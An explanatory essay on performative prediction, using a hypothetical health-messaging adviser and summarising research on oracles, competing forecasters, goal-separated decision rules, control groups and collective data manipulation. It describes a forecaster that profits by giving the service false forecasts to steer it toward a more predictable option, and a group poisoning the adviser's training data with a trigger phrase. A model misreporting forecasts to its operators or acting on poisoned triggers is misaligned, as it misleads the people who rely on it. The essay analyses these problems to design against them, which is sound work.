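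Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the forecasts. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the trained oracle predicted 6, but the company earned 7.8 when people read that forecast. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once people read it. During training, the error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read.

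That kind of error can be welcome in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating. If the health adviser forecasts how many people will have heart attacks without a campaign, the service should be pleased when its campaign makes the forecast wrong by preventing some of them.

The method is less helpful for choosing messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that an oracle can usefully answer whether a treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure occurs. The health service would likewise have to send each kind of message during some erasures, which amounts to experimenting on people. The service also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then forecast what will happen after people read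 the second one's answer.

After a year, Maria is anxious partly because of the adviser's past messages. Even a forecast that nobody reads will therefore describe how she behaves with that anxiety, not how she would have behaved if the adviser had never existed.

### Training for stability

The service could instead keep retraining the adviser until its forecasts match the behavior they produce. If this works, the service can rely on the forecasts to decide how many exercise classes to run. Ordinary retraining also doesn't directly reward the adviser for making people more predictable.

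But the forecast can become stable with any of the messages. Retraining settles on 10% if the service sends everyone the gloomy message and on 45% if it sends the encouraging one. It corrects the forecast that goes with a message but doesn't test whether another message would be better for people. De Unánue and Sobrino think institutions should not aim for an equilibrium, because deployed models and the people they affect keep changing each other. They recommend that institutions stay continuously involved. That seems right for the health adviser, since people's behavior could settle down while they remained anxious.

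### Competition between forecasters

Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each one only for being more accurate than the others. In the health case, two forecasters would each state the chance that a person exercises after each possible message. The service would send the message that received the highest forecast from either one. Each forecaster's score would be its accuracy on that message minus the other's.

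To see why this helps, suppose the service is choosing only between the encouraging and gloomy messages. A single forecaster with a logarithmic score could gain by claiming that the encouraging message gets only 8% of people to exercise, because the service would then send the gloomy message, whose result is easier to predict. This is similar to the case of the forecaster who understated how well the better medical treatment works.

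The same false forecast fails against an honest rival, because the service uses the rival's 45% forecast and sends the encouraging message. The forecaster that gave the false forecast can then expect to score 0.49 points worse than its rival. If both gave the false forecast, they would tie at zero, and either could gain 0.49 points by switching to the truth. A forecaster no longer gains by making people more predictable, because that helps both forecasters equally and the benefit cancels out.

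Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker gets its preferred action whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this.

Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A single forecaster, trained to take account of its influence, became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. But its accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. The method also worked when randomly switching off parts of the network made the two forecasts differ. This is mildly reassuring about forecasters with different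 information, a case the proofs do not cover.

The service would have to describe its options in detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecast that he won't enjoy his lunch might lead him to order something cheap. "Send an encouraging message" leaves the wording open, just as the choice of restaurant leaves the dish open. The service can still handle a long list of options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the best option. A million possible wordings would take about twenty comparisons.

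The more serious limitation is that the competition makes the forecasters honest with the service but doesn't protect the people who receive the messages. If the service cares only about how many people exercise, honest forecasts for all four messages will lead it to choose the frightening one.

### Stating the goal separately from the forecast

In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) separate predicting how people will respond from choosing what the forecaster should try to achieve. Their method first trains a predictor to estimate the chance of an outcome for each kind of person under each possible decision. Someone then states a goal as a loss function, and a simple calculation finds the decision with the lowest expected loss.

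For the health adviser, the goal makes all the difference:

- If the loss is squared forecasting error, the calculation chooses the gloomy message.
- If the loss is 1 for everyone who doesn't exercise and 0 for everyone who does, it chooses the frightening message.
- If the service adds 0.1 to that loss for each frightening message, it chooses the encouraging one, whose expected loss is 0.55 instead of 0.60.

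Kim and Perdomo call their predictor a performative omnipredictor because it serves many goals without retraining. They prove that for any collection of bounded losses, there is a predictor that does almost as well on each loss as the best decision rule in a chosen comparison set. The predictor's required complexity depends on the losses and rules rather than on how complicated people are, so it can support good decisions without a full understanding of the people concerned.

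The main benefit for the health service is that the goal is stated openly. A patients' group could ask what would change if the penalty for frightening people were set to 0.2, and the service could calculate the answer the same day.

The training method needs records of randomly assigned decisions. Like Perdomo's method of drawing forecasts at random, it also assumes that the facts about people and how they respond stay the same. Maria's year of frightening messages violates this assumption unless the service adds her anxiety and message history to the facts and allows for changes in them. A loss can include only what the service records, so if nobody measures anxiety, the penalty of 0.1 is a guess.

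### Leaving a random group unsteered

The service could pick 10,000 of the million people at random and send them no messages. If 30% of them exercise, compared with 45% of the others, the adviser is raising the share who exercise by about 15 percentage points, give or take a point for chance. The random group provides a good estimate of what people would do on average without the adviser. De Unánue and Sobrino say that nobody can observe what would have happened without a model once it is in use, which is true for any one person. They prefer a comparison with the organization's earlier practice, which the service could make by sending the group its old leaflets.

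This remedy answers the question that an accurate record leaves open more directly than the others considered here. It can also detect changes in what people want if the service asks both groups each year how much they worry about their health and what kind of advice they would like. The difference between the groups' answers would estimate how far the adviser had shifted people's preferences, a shift that Kanwal and Tran want to limit. But their formula compares average preferences, so when applied to a whole population it could miss an adviser that made half the people more anxious and the other half more complacent. The service should therefore compare the full range of answers.

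Some people in the unsteered group miss out. In a typical week, about 1,500 of them don't exercise but would have if they had received the encouraging message. The better the adviser seems to work, the stronger the case for ending the comparison, but ending it would make slow harms much harder to detect.

The comparison is also less reliable if people influence one another. Someone in the unsteered group may start walking because a friend received a message, or may pick up the friend's worries. The service could leave whole towns unsteered instead, but comparing a few dozen towns would give a much less precise estimate than comparing thousands of individuals.

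### Disclosure and collective resistance

Finally, the service could tell people that a program chooses their messages, what its goal is, and why they received a particular message. If a message stops working once Maria knows why she received it, it may have depended on her not knowing. The suggestion of a pleasant walk should pass this test. The test is only rough, because a harmless joke can also fall flat when somebody explains it.

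Knowing about the adviser gives one person little power over it. If Maria ignores her messages, a model trained on data from a million people will hardly change. An organized group can have more influence, as Moritz Hardt and three colleagues showed in a theorem published in 2023.

Imagine that 1,000 people who dislike the frightening messages add the same unusual phrase to their profiles. Whenever they receive a frightening message, they report that they didn't exercise. If one in 10,000 of the other profiles contains the phrase by chance, only about 100 other people have it. The adviser will therefore learn that frightening messages almost never work on people with this phrase. If the group makes up a share α of the records and the phrase occurs in a share ξ of everyone else's, the tactic succeeds with a probability of at least

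1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

With α at 0.001 and ξ at 0.0001, this is about 90%. The calculation assumes that the adviser fits its records as well as possible and that the service doesn't notice the trick and delete the phrase.

This protection is crude. The false reports make the adviser's data worse for everyone, and a tobacco company could organize a similar campaign. People who are isolated or easily frightened may also be the least likely to join a group. The service would do better to let people refuse certain kinds of messages, and to let an elected panel of users decide how heavily the adviser's loss function should weight fear.

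Even the panel's decision might reflect the adviser's influence, because its members would have been reading the messages for years. A converted Bob, for example, would vote for more conspiracy theories. The service could ask the unsteered group the same question and compare the answers. Agreement would be some evidence that the panel's approval didn't come from the adviser's influence. If the groups disagreed, the unsteered group wouldn't necessarily be right, because people who have learned to enjoy walking may know something that the others don't.
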